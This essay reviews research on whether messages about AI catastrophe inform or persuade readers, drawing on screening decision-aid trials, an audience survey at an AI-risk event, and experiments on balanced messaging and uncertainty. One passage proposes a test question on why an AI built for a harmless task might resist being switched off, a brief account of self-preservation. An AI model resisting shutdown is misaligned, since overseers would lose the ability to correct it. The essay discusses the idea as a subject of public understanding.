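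In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 to receive one of two decision aids. Both explained how much screening reduces deaths from breast cancer and how often it raises false alarms, but only one explained overdetection, the finding of cancers that would never have caused harm. About three weeks later, interviewers questioned the women by telephone without knowing which version each had received. The researchers counted a choice as informed if the woman had adequate knowledge and her attitude towards screening matched whether she intended to have it.

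| Result after about three weeks | With overdetection information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% |
| Positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |
| Informed choice | 24% | 15% |

With this decision aid, the share of women who intended to be screened was 13 percentage points lower, and the share who made an informed choice was 9 points higher. An organisation that wanted to inform women would therefore prefer it, although a programme that wanted as many women as possible to attend would call it a failure.

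The size of the improvement depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. When Hersch and colleagues considered only whether women understood the concepts, 50% of those told about overdetection made an informed choice, compared with 19% of the others, a gap of about 30 points instead of 9. Which measure is fairer depends on whether women need to know the numbers as well as the concepts. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since the questions covered overdetection and only one group's decision aid explained it.

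In both groups, most women still failed the main knowledge test. Of those who passed, at least four in five also had intentions that matched their attitudes, so lack of knowledge accounted for most of the uninformed choices. Attitudes and intentions also fell by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the information changed both together.

*Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports that the two groups still differed in knowledge after two years. Of the women told about overdetection, 34.4% had an adequate grasp of the concepts, compared with 20.1% of the others. The groups had also differed in their intentions to be screened, but similar proportions had attended by then, 55.1% of the women told about overdetection and 56.0% of the others.

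Trials elsewhere show that a decision aid can lower screening attendance or leave it almost unchanged. In Italy, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* found that an aid raised informed choice from 36.9% to 43.9%, while 84% of women attended with it and 83% without. In France, *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) found that an aid lowered attendance. Attendance alone does not show how well either aid informed the women who received it.

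### Measuring concern

Concern is easier to measure than knowledge, because nobody needs to decide what the right answer is. A researcher can ask "How worried are you about losing control of AI?" and offer a scale from 1 to 7. But a single answer is rather unreliable, since the same person might choose 4 today and 5 tomorrow. Researchers therefore often average the answers to several questions.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combines eight questions into a scale of Americans' concerns about AI. It reports a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87 out of 1, which means that people who were concerned about one item tended to be concerned about the others. But the items included an AI robot recommending cancer treatment and scammers using AI phone calls to get people's personal details, so someone could score highly without ever having thought about AI catastrophe.

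### Why survey answers mislead

In her chapter of the FDA guide, Julie Downs warns against relying on surveys that people fill in straight after seeing a message. Some respondents want to help the researcher or make a good impression, so they give the answer they think they should. She calls this a demand effect and expects it to be strongest when the purpose of the message is obvious. For example, someone who has just read about the dangers of smoking can guess what to say when a researcher asks how they feel about it.

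*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, before they took audience questions. Audience members were asked before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Among the 89 people whose two responses could be matched, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%.

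People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move only in large steps, and it exaggerates the change. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one.

The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he was also running the survey. They knew the organisers planned to compare their answers from before and after the session. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity could only partly relieve it. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from this pressure and how much from the arguments.

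People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who knew little beforehand. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. But Downs warns that people are poor judges of how much they know, because they often don't realise what they are missing. The survey didn't test knowledge, so these people may have understood the arguments better or only felt that they did.

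Downs also warns about stated intentions. People overlook the practical details that will get in their way, and the vaguer an intention is, the less well it predicts what they will do. Someone who plans to give blood at 3:15 today is more likely to do it than someone who generally intends to help others. It is therefore better to ask "Will you email your representative about the audit bill tonight?" than "Would you take action on AI?", and better still to count the emails.

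In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed. The polling company wouldn't let the researchers show the link until the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, a campaign that relied on these stated intentions would have expected about 14 times as many signatures as it got.

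Random assignment solves the problem that people who choose to read a message may already differ from those who don't. Downs points out that diners who order from children's menus probably drink fewer martinis, but the menu isn't the cause. Similarly, subscribers to an AI safety newsletter may have been worried before they subscribed.

Random assignment alone doesn't remove demand effects, because people who receive a persuasive message can still guess its purpose. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether Americans would support science funding more after using an AI tool to write about how cuts could delay their own medical care. A comparison group read a story, also designed to encourage support for science, about a girl whose cancer treatment had cured her. If both groups felt equal pressure to support science, that pressure couldn't explain a difference between them. Another group used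 the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, to account for any effect of writing with an AI.

A study of AI leaflets could use the same design by comparing a new leaflet with an existing one that argues for the same policy. It could also bring in interviewers with no stake in the result, as Downs suggests.

### Two leaflets, two winners

In a hypothetical example, a researcher randomly assigns people to read one of two leaflets about AI catastrophe. Both groups start with a mean concern of 4.0 on a 7-point scale and a mean quiz score of 5.0 out of 10. After reading, participants also judge whether each claim in a list is true or false.

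| Measure after reading | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean concern (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Mean quiz score (out of 10) | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| True claims accepted | 80% | 75% |
| False claims accepted | 60% | 25% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 50 points |

Leaflet A raised concern by 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 for leaflet B. But B raised quiz scores by 2.8 points, compared with 0.2 for A, and B's readers were much better at telling true claims from false ones. The choice between them depends on whether the goal is to raise concern or to inform voters.

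If the researcher had tested only true claims, A would also have seemed slightly more informative, because its readers accepted 80% of them, compared with 75% for B's. But A's readers were more likely to accept claims in general. If the list contained equal numbers of true and false claims, they accepted 70% of all the claims, compared with 50% for B's.

Leaflet B's mean concern is also misleading. Half the readers became more concerned by 1.2 points and half became less concerned by 1.0, so the mean rose by only 0.1. The average reader's concern moved by 1.1 points in one direction or the other, almost as much as if every reader of A had moved by 1.2. Someone who saw only the mean might conclude that B had hardly affected anyone.

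Even if we know that concern rose in half the readers and fell in the other half, we can't tell whether the leaflet brought the two groups closer together or moved them further apart. Suppose the readers whose concern rose went from 3.0 to 4.2, and those whose concern fell went from 5.0 to 4.0. The gap between the groups would shrink from 2.0 to 0.2. If instead the first group went from 5.0 to 6.2 and the second from 3.0 to 2.0, the gap would grow from 2.0 to 4.2. The final mean would be 4.1 in both cases.

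To tell these results apart, the researcher has to question each person before and after they read a leaflet, and report the spread of answers as well as the mean. Some people would give a different number the second time anyway, so the researcher also needs a group that reads neither leaflet to measure that change.

### When there is no answer key

Researchers have no correct probability to compare people's estimates with, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and experts disagree. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. They also asked their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the audience's estimates. An audience member who moved from 50% to 70% moved further from the typical researcher's answer, but not necessarily further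 from the truth.

Waiting to see what happens would do little to show whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and another puts it at 50%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first person gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 50%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.8 to 1. Forecasters normally show their skill over many predictions, but this one can be tested only once. Researchers therefore shouldn't mark people's estimates as right or wrong.

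They can still catch contradictions. For example, a catastrophe within five years is also a catastrophe within ten, so anyone who thinks one is more likely within five years than within ten has made a mistake, whatever the true probabilities are.

Researchers can also test whether people understand the mechanisms that experts worry about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. So even experts can think catastrophic risks warrant concern without being familiar with a basic argument for that view.

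A test for the public should ask about the idea without jargon. For example, it could ask why some researchers expect a system built for a harmless task to resist being switched off. The correct answer is that the system couldn't finish its task if it were off. Someone who finds this argument unconvincing can still give that answer, so the question measures understanding without requiring agreement.

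Knowledge of documented events is easier to test, if sources agree about them. For example, people can be right or wrong about whether OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards before the Hugging Face hack. Asking whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack over the weekend would be a poor test, because reports conflict.

Readers can also be right or wrong about the range of expert opinion, even though the probability itself is not an established fact. Someone who puts the risk at 70% can still know that the median estimate among researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%. The AI experts surveyed in 2025 fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A good test could be to have readers explain why each group thinks as it does, then have members of both groups mark the answers.

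Cancer researchers have a milder version of this problem, because estimates of overdetection differ widely. In *Authors' response*, Hersch, Copp and colleagues (2020) say that when they studied how much overdetection women would accept, they presented a wide range of levels to reflect the published estimates, instead of relying on one. Even a single source can give more than one figure. According to *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, screening overdiagnoses an estimated 11% of breast cancers from the point of view of the whole population, and about 19% from that of a woman invited to screening. Anyone writing a test question has to specify which figure they mean. Similarly, if they ask about AI researchers' estimates, they have to name the survey, the outcome and the period it covers.

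Researchers can also test what people know about a policy. For an audit law, they can ask which companies it covers, who carries out the audits and what happens when a model fails, then check the answers against the law's text. The text can't show whether the law would prevent a catastrophe, but researchers can still test whether people know the evidence, such as whether auditors found dangerous faults in a trial.

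Finally, researchers can check whether people's choices fit their own values and estimates. The voter in the earlier audit example should back the law only if it has more than a one in six chance of averting serious harm. If that voter puts the chance at 10% and backs the law anyway, they may have misunderstood the question or may care about something the scores leave out, and researchers could ask which. Two voters who put the chance at 5% and 40% could both pass this check while voting in opposite ways. But a voter who took the 40% figure from a frightening film would also pass, so the check is useful only alongside a test of knowledge.

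### What each aim needs at a minimum

Communicators with different aims need different measures, although some of the questions overlap.

| When | To inform a decision | To raise concern or support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Values that bear on the choice, knowledge of material facts | Concern about AI catastrophe, support for a named policy |
| Straight afterwards | Material facts, at least one application question, true and false claims, the choice itself | Concern and support again, with the spread of answers |
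| Weeks or months later | The same facts, and whether the choice still fits the person's values | Concern and support again, plus signatures, letters or votes |
| As a check | Concern, reported but not counted as success or failure | True and false claims, to find out whether the message misled people |

Testing whether a message informs decisions and testing whether it raises concern both require a randomly chosen comparison group that answers the same questions. An advocate could leave out the questions that ask people to judge true and false claims and still learn whether the message raised concern, but not whether it did so by misleading people.

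The later questions matter because early effects can disappear. In Battiston and colleagues' study, people who had just read the pessimistic statement were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to want politicians to intervene on AI and automation. About two months later, the researchers found no difference. They could reach only 2,991 people for the follow-up, and a US presidential election had taken place in between, so they might have missed a small lasting effect.

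There is no single right delay before measuring what people know and think. Hersch and colleagues waited about three weeks for their main results, and Reder and Kolip (2017), in *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, asked their questions immediately and again after three months. The best guide is the date of the decision. If a referendum is six weeks after a leaflet arrives, what people know and think in six weeks matters more than what they say on the day they receive it.

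People also drop out, and those who remain may be unusually interested in the subject. In the Italian screening trial, only 1,001 of 2,119 women completed the study. Researchers can avoid some of this loss where official records exist. The Danish team took screening attendance from a national database, so this measure didn't depend on people answering another questionnaire. A campaign could similarly count the letters that reach a legislator's office.

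A small organisation may not be able to afford a randomised trial. Downs thinks that carefully comparing one group before and after a message is better than nothing, as long as everyone understands the limits of the comparison. An organisation with a few hundred pounds could ask 50 readers ten questions about material facts before they see a leaflet, and the same ten a month later.

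## Experiments that compare balanced with persuasive messages

Experiments on vaccines, nuclear power and climate change suggest that scientists and journalists usually lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, though they often worry that they will. Scientists may also fear for their credibility when they advocate a policy, but the experiments suggest that this loss is usually small too. A persuasive message can still win more support than a balanced one, even when its readers trust it less.

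### Five rules for informing people

In 2020, Michael Blastland and four colleagues published "Five rules for evidence communication" in *Nature*, for experts who want to help people decide without steering them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) summarise the rules as follows in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. The examples, for a leaflet about an AI audit law, are invented.

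| Rule | What the communicator should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Help people choose instead of pushing them towards one option | Present the vote as the reader's own choice |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Give the benefits, costs and risks of each option, and show how much evidence there is for each claim | Cover both the faults that audits might catch and the products they might delay |
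| Disclose uncertainties | Describe how uncertain the evidence is | Give the range of estimates of how often audits would prevent harm |
| State evidence quality | Explain how good the evidence is | Make clear that these estimates rest on expert judgement, not past cases |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Correct common misunderstandings in advance | If many people think the law bans chatbots, explain that it doesn't |

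Balance is the hardest of these to apply to AI. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people learned that bypass surgery helps 75% of patients with angina, a type of chest pain. Some then read two testimonials, one from a patient surgery had helped and one from a patient it hadn't. Others read four, three of them from patients it had helped, which matched the 75%. The equal split looked fair but misrepresented the odds, and the people who read it were less likely to choose surgery.

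A writer on AI catastrophe has no figure like the 75% to match. Giving equal space to a researcher who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses it might overstate either side, and nobody can work out by how much. The writer can at least report how many researchers hold each view, if they have been surveyed.

### Less trust but more support

Kerr and colleagues tested the rules by rewriting persuasive texts from British authorities. Three of the rules' five authors were on the team, so they had some stake in the result, but the team registered its main outcomes before collecting data.

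Their first experiment, in April 2021, involved 2,928 UK adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged vaccination and described the vaccines as "safe and effective". It listed minor side effects but not how common they were. The balanced text presented vaccination as a personal choice. It gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of side effects, and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last and that the vaccines don't alter DNA or affect fertility. About 980 people read each of these texts, and the rest read the persuasive text with one sentence added for each rule.

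The other experiment asked 1,034 UK adults about building a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text came from government policy documents that argued for one, and the balanced text added drawbacks, uncertainties and corrections. In both experiments, people rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Persuasive text | Balanced text | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08, not significant |
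| Vaccines: trust in its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09, not significant |
| Vaccines: intention to get vaccinated | No significant difference | No significant difference | – |
| Nuclear power: trust in the information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear power: trust in its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |
| Nuclear power: support for a new plant | Significantly higher | Significantly lower | – |

The vaccine texts therefore had about the same effect on trust and intentions. In the nuclear experiment, readers trusted the balanced text slightly more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the balanced text trusted the information more than about 57% of the persuasive text's readers did. But readers of the persuasive text supported the plant more, whatever they had thought of nuclear power beforehand.

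People can trust a one-sided text less and still agree with it more. A plausible explanation is that readers who suspect a text is one-sided still don't know what its author left out, so they can't weigh drawbacks they have never heard of.

Kerr and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support, the balanced text lowered it, or both, because they didn't measure support before people read the texts. They also didn't make support a primary outcome, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

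These results also don't show which text left people better informed. Readers rated the two nuclear texts about equally easy to understand, but such ratings don't test understanding. The persuasive text's readers may have supported the plant more because they didn't know its drawbacks, or the balanced text's readers may have supported it less because they gave minor drawbacks too much weight. Only a test of knowledge could help to tell these explanations apart.

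### Why nuclear power is closer to AI

Getting vaccinated is mostly a personal decision, and people who do it get much of the benefit themselves. A new power plant needs a collective decision, as does an audit law or a pause in AI development. One person's opinion hardly affects a collective decision, so few people have much reason to look for what a leaflet about it omits, and they have more reason to check a leaflet about their own vaccination.

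Opinion was also more evenly divided on nuclear power than on vaccines. Most people in the vaccine experiment already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, which left less room for a text to change their minds.

Nuclear power is still an imperfect match for AI, because engineers have decades of experience with nuclear plants and nobody has any with superhuman AI. The persuasive text also promoted nuclear power, while campaigners on AI catastrophe want people to fear AI. Kerr and colleagues tested persuasion only in favour of vaccines and nuclear power, and suggest that future experiments include messages that argue against them. Until someone tests such messages, it is risky to assume that a one-sided warning about AI would have the same effect as a one-sided case for nuclear power.

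### Winning over sceptics

People's earlier beliefs explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In both, people who started with negative or neutral views trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, and those with negative views also mentally argued with the balanced text less. People who started with favourable views trusted both texts about equally, and the vaccine sample contained many more of them than the other sample. The about 14% of the vaccine sample with the most positive views of vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

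This suggests that balanced messages help an AI safety group most with people who doubt its case. A legislator who thinks talk of catastrophe is hype may trust a briefing more if it covers the costs of regulation. The group's own members might not notice the difference, or might prefer the one-sided version.

Even sceptics don't always trust a transparent message more than a one-sided one. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to rank four messages by trustworthiness. Of these, 28% most trusted a fully transparent message, which gave benefits and harms as absolute risks, and 29% most trusted a message that gave only the benefit, as "90% effectiveness".

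The message that the fewest people ranked first (19%) gave the benefit as a relative risk and the harms as absolute risks, the mismatch that Brown criticises. People may have recognised this trick or disliked something else about the message. They also saw all four messages together, which rarely happens outside a survey, so the ranking doesn't show how much they would have trusted each one alone.

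### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Kerr and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiments can't show which rule caused the results. Other researchers have tested the effect of disclosing uncertainty by itself.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some read nothing more, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others learned only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

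When the researchers pooled the results of all four experiments, a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it (*d* = −0.03). The vague wording reduced trust more, both in the number (*d* = −0.55) and in its source (*d* = −0.21). Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* summarises a later study in which researchers found the same pattern with COVID-19 statistics among more than 10,000 people in 12 countries.

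People who learn that a figure is uncertain should trust it less, so a communicator who wants to inform them shouldn't count every loss of trust in the figure as a failure. A loss of trust in the source is more worrying, because the source has just been honest about the uncertainty.

van der Bles and colleagues also tried their approach on the BBC News website. In October 2019, readers of a live article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of the 1,531 readers who took part, those who saw the range recognised that the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" alone did not make people noticeably more aware of the uncertainty.

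In one of the online experiments, giving a wide range did not significantly reduce people's trust in a figure. They read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. But people who saw only the range, without the central figure, trusted it less. A writer reporting a survey of AI researchers might therefore do better to give the median estimate and the range around it than to write that the risk is "somewhere between 2% and 90%".

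The unemployment range, however, came from the limits of a survey, while a range of estimates for AI catastrophe comes mainly from disagreement among experts. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that, in the studies it covered, communicating disagreement among scientists never had positive effects, while communicating error ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral ones. Readers might take "5%, with a range from 1% to 50%" as a measurement with a wide margin of error, which would be wrong but less damaging than seeing it as disagreement. A communicator who explains that the experts disagree would inform readers better but might lose some of their trust.

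Communicating uncertainty appears to do little harm to trust in the source, on average. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect; 23 of the studies found no significant effect in either direction. Most used fictitious situations with no real communicator, so they can't show how people would react to an AI company or a campaign they already dislike.

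### When the answer depends on the reader

An average effect of zero can hide gains among some readers and losses among others. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an uncertain message more when it conflicts with what they already believe.

In their larger experiment, 1,001 Americans first rated whether extreme weather had become more common since 1900. Participants then read that hurricanes in the United States either had or had not become more frequent. For half of each group, the researchers added that the evidence was uncertain and explained why.

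When the message left out the uncertainty, people trusted it much more if it agreed with their earlier beliefs. Those beliefs made almost no difference when the uncertainty was included. Including it raised trust among people whose beliefs conflicted with the evidence and lowered trust among people whose beliefs matched it. This happened whichever claim people read, so the effect wasn't limited to people who doubt climate change.

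Dries and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 601 Americans on whether COVID-19 vaccines are linked to a type of facial paralysis. When they analysed the two claims separately, the pattern was clear only for people who read that there was no link. The researchers think the group who read that there was a link may have contained too few people with strong views. In the earlier immigration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, prior attitudes didn't change how people reacted to uncertainty, possibly because a migration figure is less contentious than a claim about vaccine safety.

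An AI safety group that tests a leaflet on its own supporters could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The supporters might trust the leaflet less because of a passage acknowledging uncertainty, and the group might then cut that passage even though it would have reassured sceptics.

Sceptics may also trust a message more without having learned anything from it. Dries and colleagues suggest that people see uncertain evidence as less at odds with their beliefs. A sceptic may trust an uncertain warning about AI because the uncertainty makes it easier to keep believing that the risk is small.

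Readers' beliefs followed a different pattern from their trust. Those who read that hurricanes had increased were less convinced of it when they also read that the evidence was uncertain. This included people who had expected an increase and who trusted the uncertain version less. They reasonably moved away from their earlier view because the evidence for it was weaker than it might have been.

### Less action and less reach

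Admitting uncertainty can reduce people's willingness to act more than it reduces their trust in the communicator. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States that tested information about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. People were less likely to say they would wear glasses after learning how uncertain the benefit was. The researchers note that it is logical to be less keen on doing something when you are less sure it will help. A campaign for an AI law should likewise expect less support if it admits that nobody knows how well the law would work.

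Science messages also spread less online when they express uncertainty, according to Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. A careful post about AI risk could inform each reader better than an alarming one but inform fewer people overall because fewer see it.

However, false certainty can do harm later. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. They found that communicating uncertainty at the start protected the authority from losing trust when the findings changed. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a trial of vaccine announcements, similarly concluded that unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage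 in the long run.

This matters for AI because the evidence changes every few months. A campaigner who states confidently that models can't yet do something, or that catastrophe will come by a certain year, may later have to tell the same audience something different.

### A story that tried not to persuade

Stories such as *AI 2027* can persuade readers whether or not the writer means them to. Freeman and colleagues tried to write a story that would help readers without influencing their decision. They invented a drug and asked 1,309 UK adults whether they would license it. About half read the facts as bullet points, and the others read the same facts in a journalist's account of researching the drug for a friend with the disease.

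The researchers gave the drug roughly balanced benefits and risks, and kept strongly emotional language out of the story. They call the story a "process narrative" because it follows someone working through the evidence instead of showing how a patient's treatment turned out. Dahlstrom and Scheufele similarly propose telling stories about how scientists reason.

| Measure | Story | Bullet points |
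|---|---|---|
| Engagement (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.48 |
| Facts recalled (out of 10) | 5.80 | 5.55 |
| Comprehension with the text in view (out of 5) | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| Support for licensing (0 to 100) | 58.4 | 63.1 |

People who read the story found it slightly more engaging and remembered a little more, although they also spent longer reading. The difference in comprehension could easily be due to chance. But the story made people less willing to license the drug (*d* = 0.18), a larger effect than the gains in engagement and recall. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they thought the text was trying to persuade them.

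Freeman and colleagues suspect that a small difference in wording was responsible. The bullet points referred to a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the common serious side effects. One reader of the bullet points wasn't sure whether the drug had blinded anyone. But the recall results don't fit this explanation well, since 34% of the story's readers answered that no blindness had been reported, compared with 28% of the others. The researchers also consider that the story may have made the risks feel more real. Its readers did rate the drug as riskier and the language as more emotional.

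The researchers had no stake in whether the imaginary drug was licensed, and they had run two pilot studies to improve the texts, but they still influenced people's decisions by accident. Someone writing a scenario about AI catastrophe has a much more frightening subject and probably a strong opinion, so they should expect to influence readers by accident too. Freeman and colleagues recommend testing a text on readers before releasing it when readers' responses are crucial.

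### Scientists who take sides

A scientist can give accurate, balanced information and also say which policy they favour. In summer 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this harms a scientist's credibility. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, one of the team explains that they asked Americans to read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The researchers used statements with six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

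Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or made one specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 people in the sample viewed him more suspiciously only when he called for new nuclear power plants. This is most likely because nuclear power is so controversial, which would mean that people object more to a scientist's particular opinion than to the scientist having one.

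If the same is true of AI, researchers may lose little credibility by calling for safety audits, because most people already support such rules, and may lose more by calling for a halt to AI development. But Wilson was an academic with nothing to sell, whereas many people who warn about AI work for companies that build it. Conservatives were unconvinced when Engagious quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and some critics see such warnings as marketing.

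Participants also read only one post by a stranger, whereas a scientist who campaigns for years might become known mainly as a campaigner. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to say anything without considering the consequences for themselves, the scientific community and their audience (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

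*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared a scientist who only gave information with one who backed an uncontroversial solution and one who backed a controversial solution, and measured how credible people found scientists as a whole. An experiment with the same design could show whether one AI researcher's call for a halt makes people trust other AI researchers less.

### A trial for AI messages

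None of these experiments compared a balanced message about AI catastrophe with a persuasive one while measuring comprehension, trust and support. Kerr and colleagues measured trust and support, but their messages were about vaccines and nuclear power. Freeman and colleagues tested comprehension as well, but both of their texts were meant to be balanced. Johanna used fearful and hopeful articles about AI but didn't test comprehension.

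To fill this gap, a trial could randomly assign people to read a balanced leaflet on an AI audit law, a one-sided leaflet in favour of it, or nothing. Comparing each leaflet group with the group that read nothing would show whether the one-sided leaflet raised support or the balanced one lowered it, which the nuclear experiment couldn't show.

A fourth group could read the balanced leaflet with an explicit recommendation to support the law. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that a message could contain everything the five rules require and still recommend a choice, but they didn't test one. Many honest advocates would want to send that kind of message. If readers understood and trusted it as much as the leaflet without the recommendation, and supported the law more, advocates would have less reason to leave out the case against the law.

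The trial would have to be fairly large, because the effects are likely to be small. Freeman and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,300 people in two groups for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.18. Four groups of that size would require 2,600 people, and more if researchers wanted to question participants again months later or compare sceptics with people already worried.

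## Whether the case for action on AI justifies persuasion

In his chapter of the FDA guide, Brewer says communicators should try to change behaviour only when they know the best course of action, and he uses two kinds of cancer screening as examples. Regular screening and early treatment can prevent cervical cancer, and more than half of the women who die from it were rarely or never screened, so Brewer thinks health officials should clearly tell eligible women to get screened. Medical studies conflict on whether men should have prostate screening, so he would leave that decision to each man.

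Brewer doesn't require certainty. He accepts advising older adults to get a flu shot every year, even though nobody can say how well each year's shot will work. He also accepts advice based on an "abundance of caution", such as governments discouraging travel to countries at war. Campaigners on AI catastrophe could appeal to the same caution, but staying at home reliably keeps a traveller out of a foreign war and usually means giving up little. A worldwide halt to AI development is untried and might mean giving up a great deal.

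### The argument for persuasion

To meet Brewer's condition and show that persuasion is worth the trouble, a campaigner needs something like these four premises:

1. The risk of AI catastrophe is large enough that acting now beats waiting for better evidence, on almost any set of values.
2. Campaigners know which action to take.
3. Informing people will not build enough support in time.
4. Persuading them will, without costs that cancel the gain.

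If all four premises are true, a group that only informs people could fail to prevent a disaster it might have prevented by persuading them. But the plausibility of each premise depends on what the campaign asks for, and an argument that supports safety audits may not support a worldwide halt.

### Acting now or waiting

A measure is worth taking if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is greater than the loss the measure causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and an audit law would cause a loss of 1 unit by delaying products. The law is worth passing if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares ten times as much about delayed products, it must lower the chance by more than 1 point. If the law would lower it by 2 points, people with either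 set of values should support it.

Suppose a worldwide halt would mean a loss of 100 units. For the first person to be better off, the halt must reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. The second person counts the loss as 1,000 units, and so would be no better off even if catastrophe were certain and the halt were sure to prevent it. It is therefore reasonable to say that people with "almost any values" should support a fairly effective measure that involves little loss, but not that they should support a halt, unless the danger is very great. MIRI thinks it is, though experts disagree widely about the probability.

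Advocates also argue that governments can lift a halt later but can't reverse extinction. MIRI (2024) says in its communications strategy that it isn't building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because the abilities that worry it most can't really be demonstrated, and "by the time they can, it will be too late". If that is right, a government that waits for conclusive proof may not get it until it can no longer act.

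This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence. But delay can do irreversible harm too, for example to patients who die before AI helps find a cure. MIRI itself thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and wants people to build them once they know how to do it safely.

People who are unsure about a halt may still want to be able to impose one. MIRI makes a less dramatic request of governments and AI laboratories, which is to install an "off-switch": international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that could stop dangerous development later. This would be less disruptive than halting now, and more people could support it, whatever they think the risk is.

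### Which action to take

People who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about what to do. MIRI wants to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises.

ControlAI, another advocacy organisation, wants to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it lists policies that countries could adopt straight away. These would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and precursors such as automated AI research, and allow other advanced AI development only under licence. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for less than either group, since they want governments to be able to slow automated AI research later.

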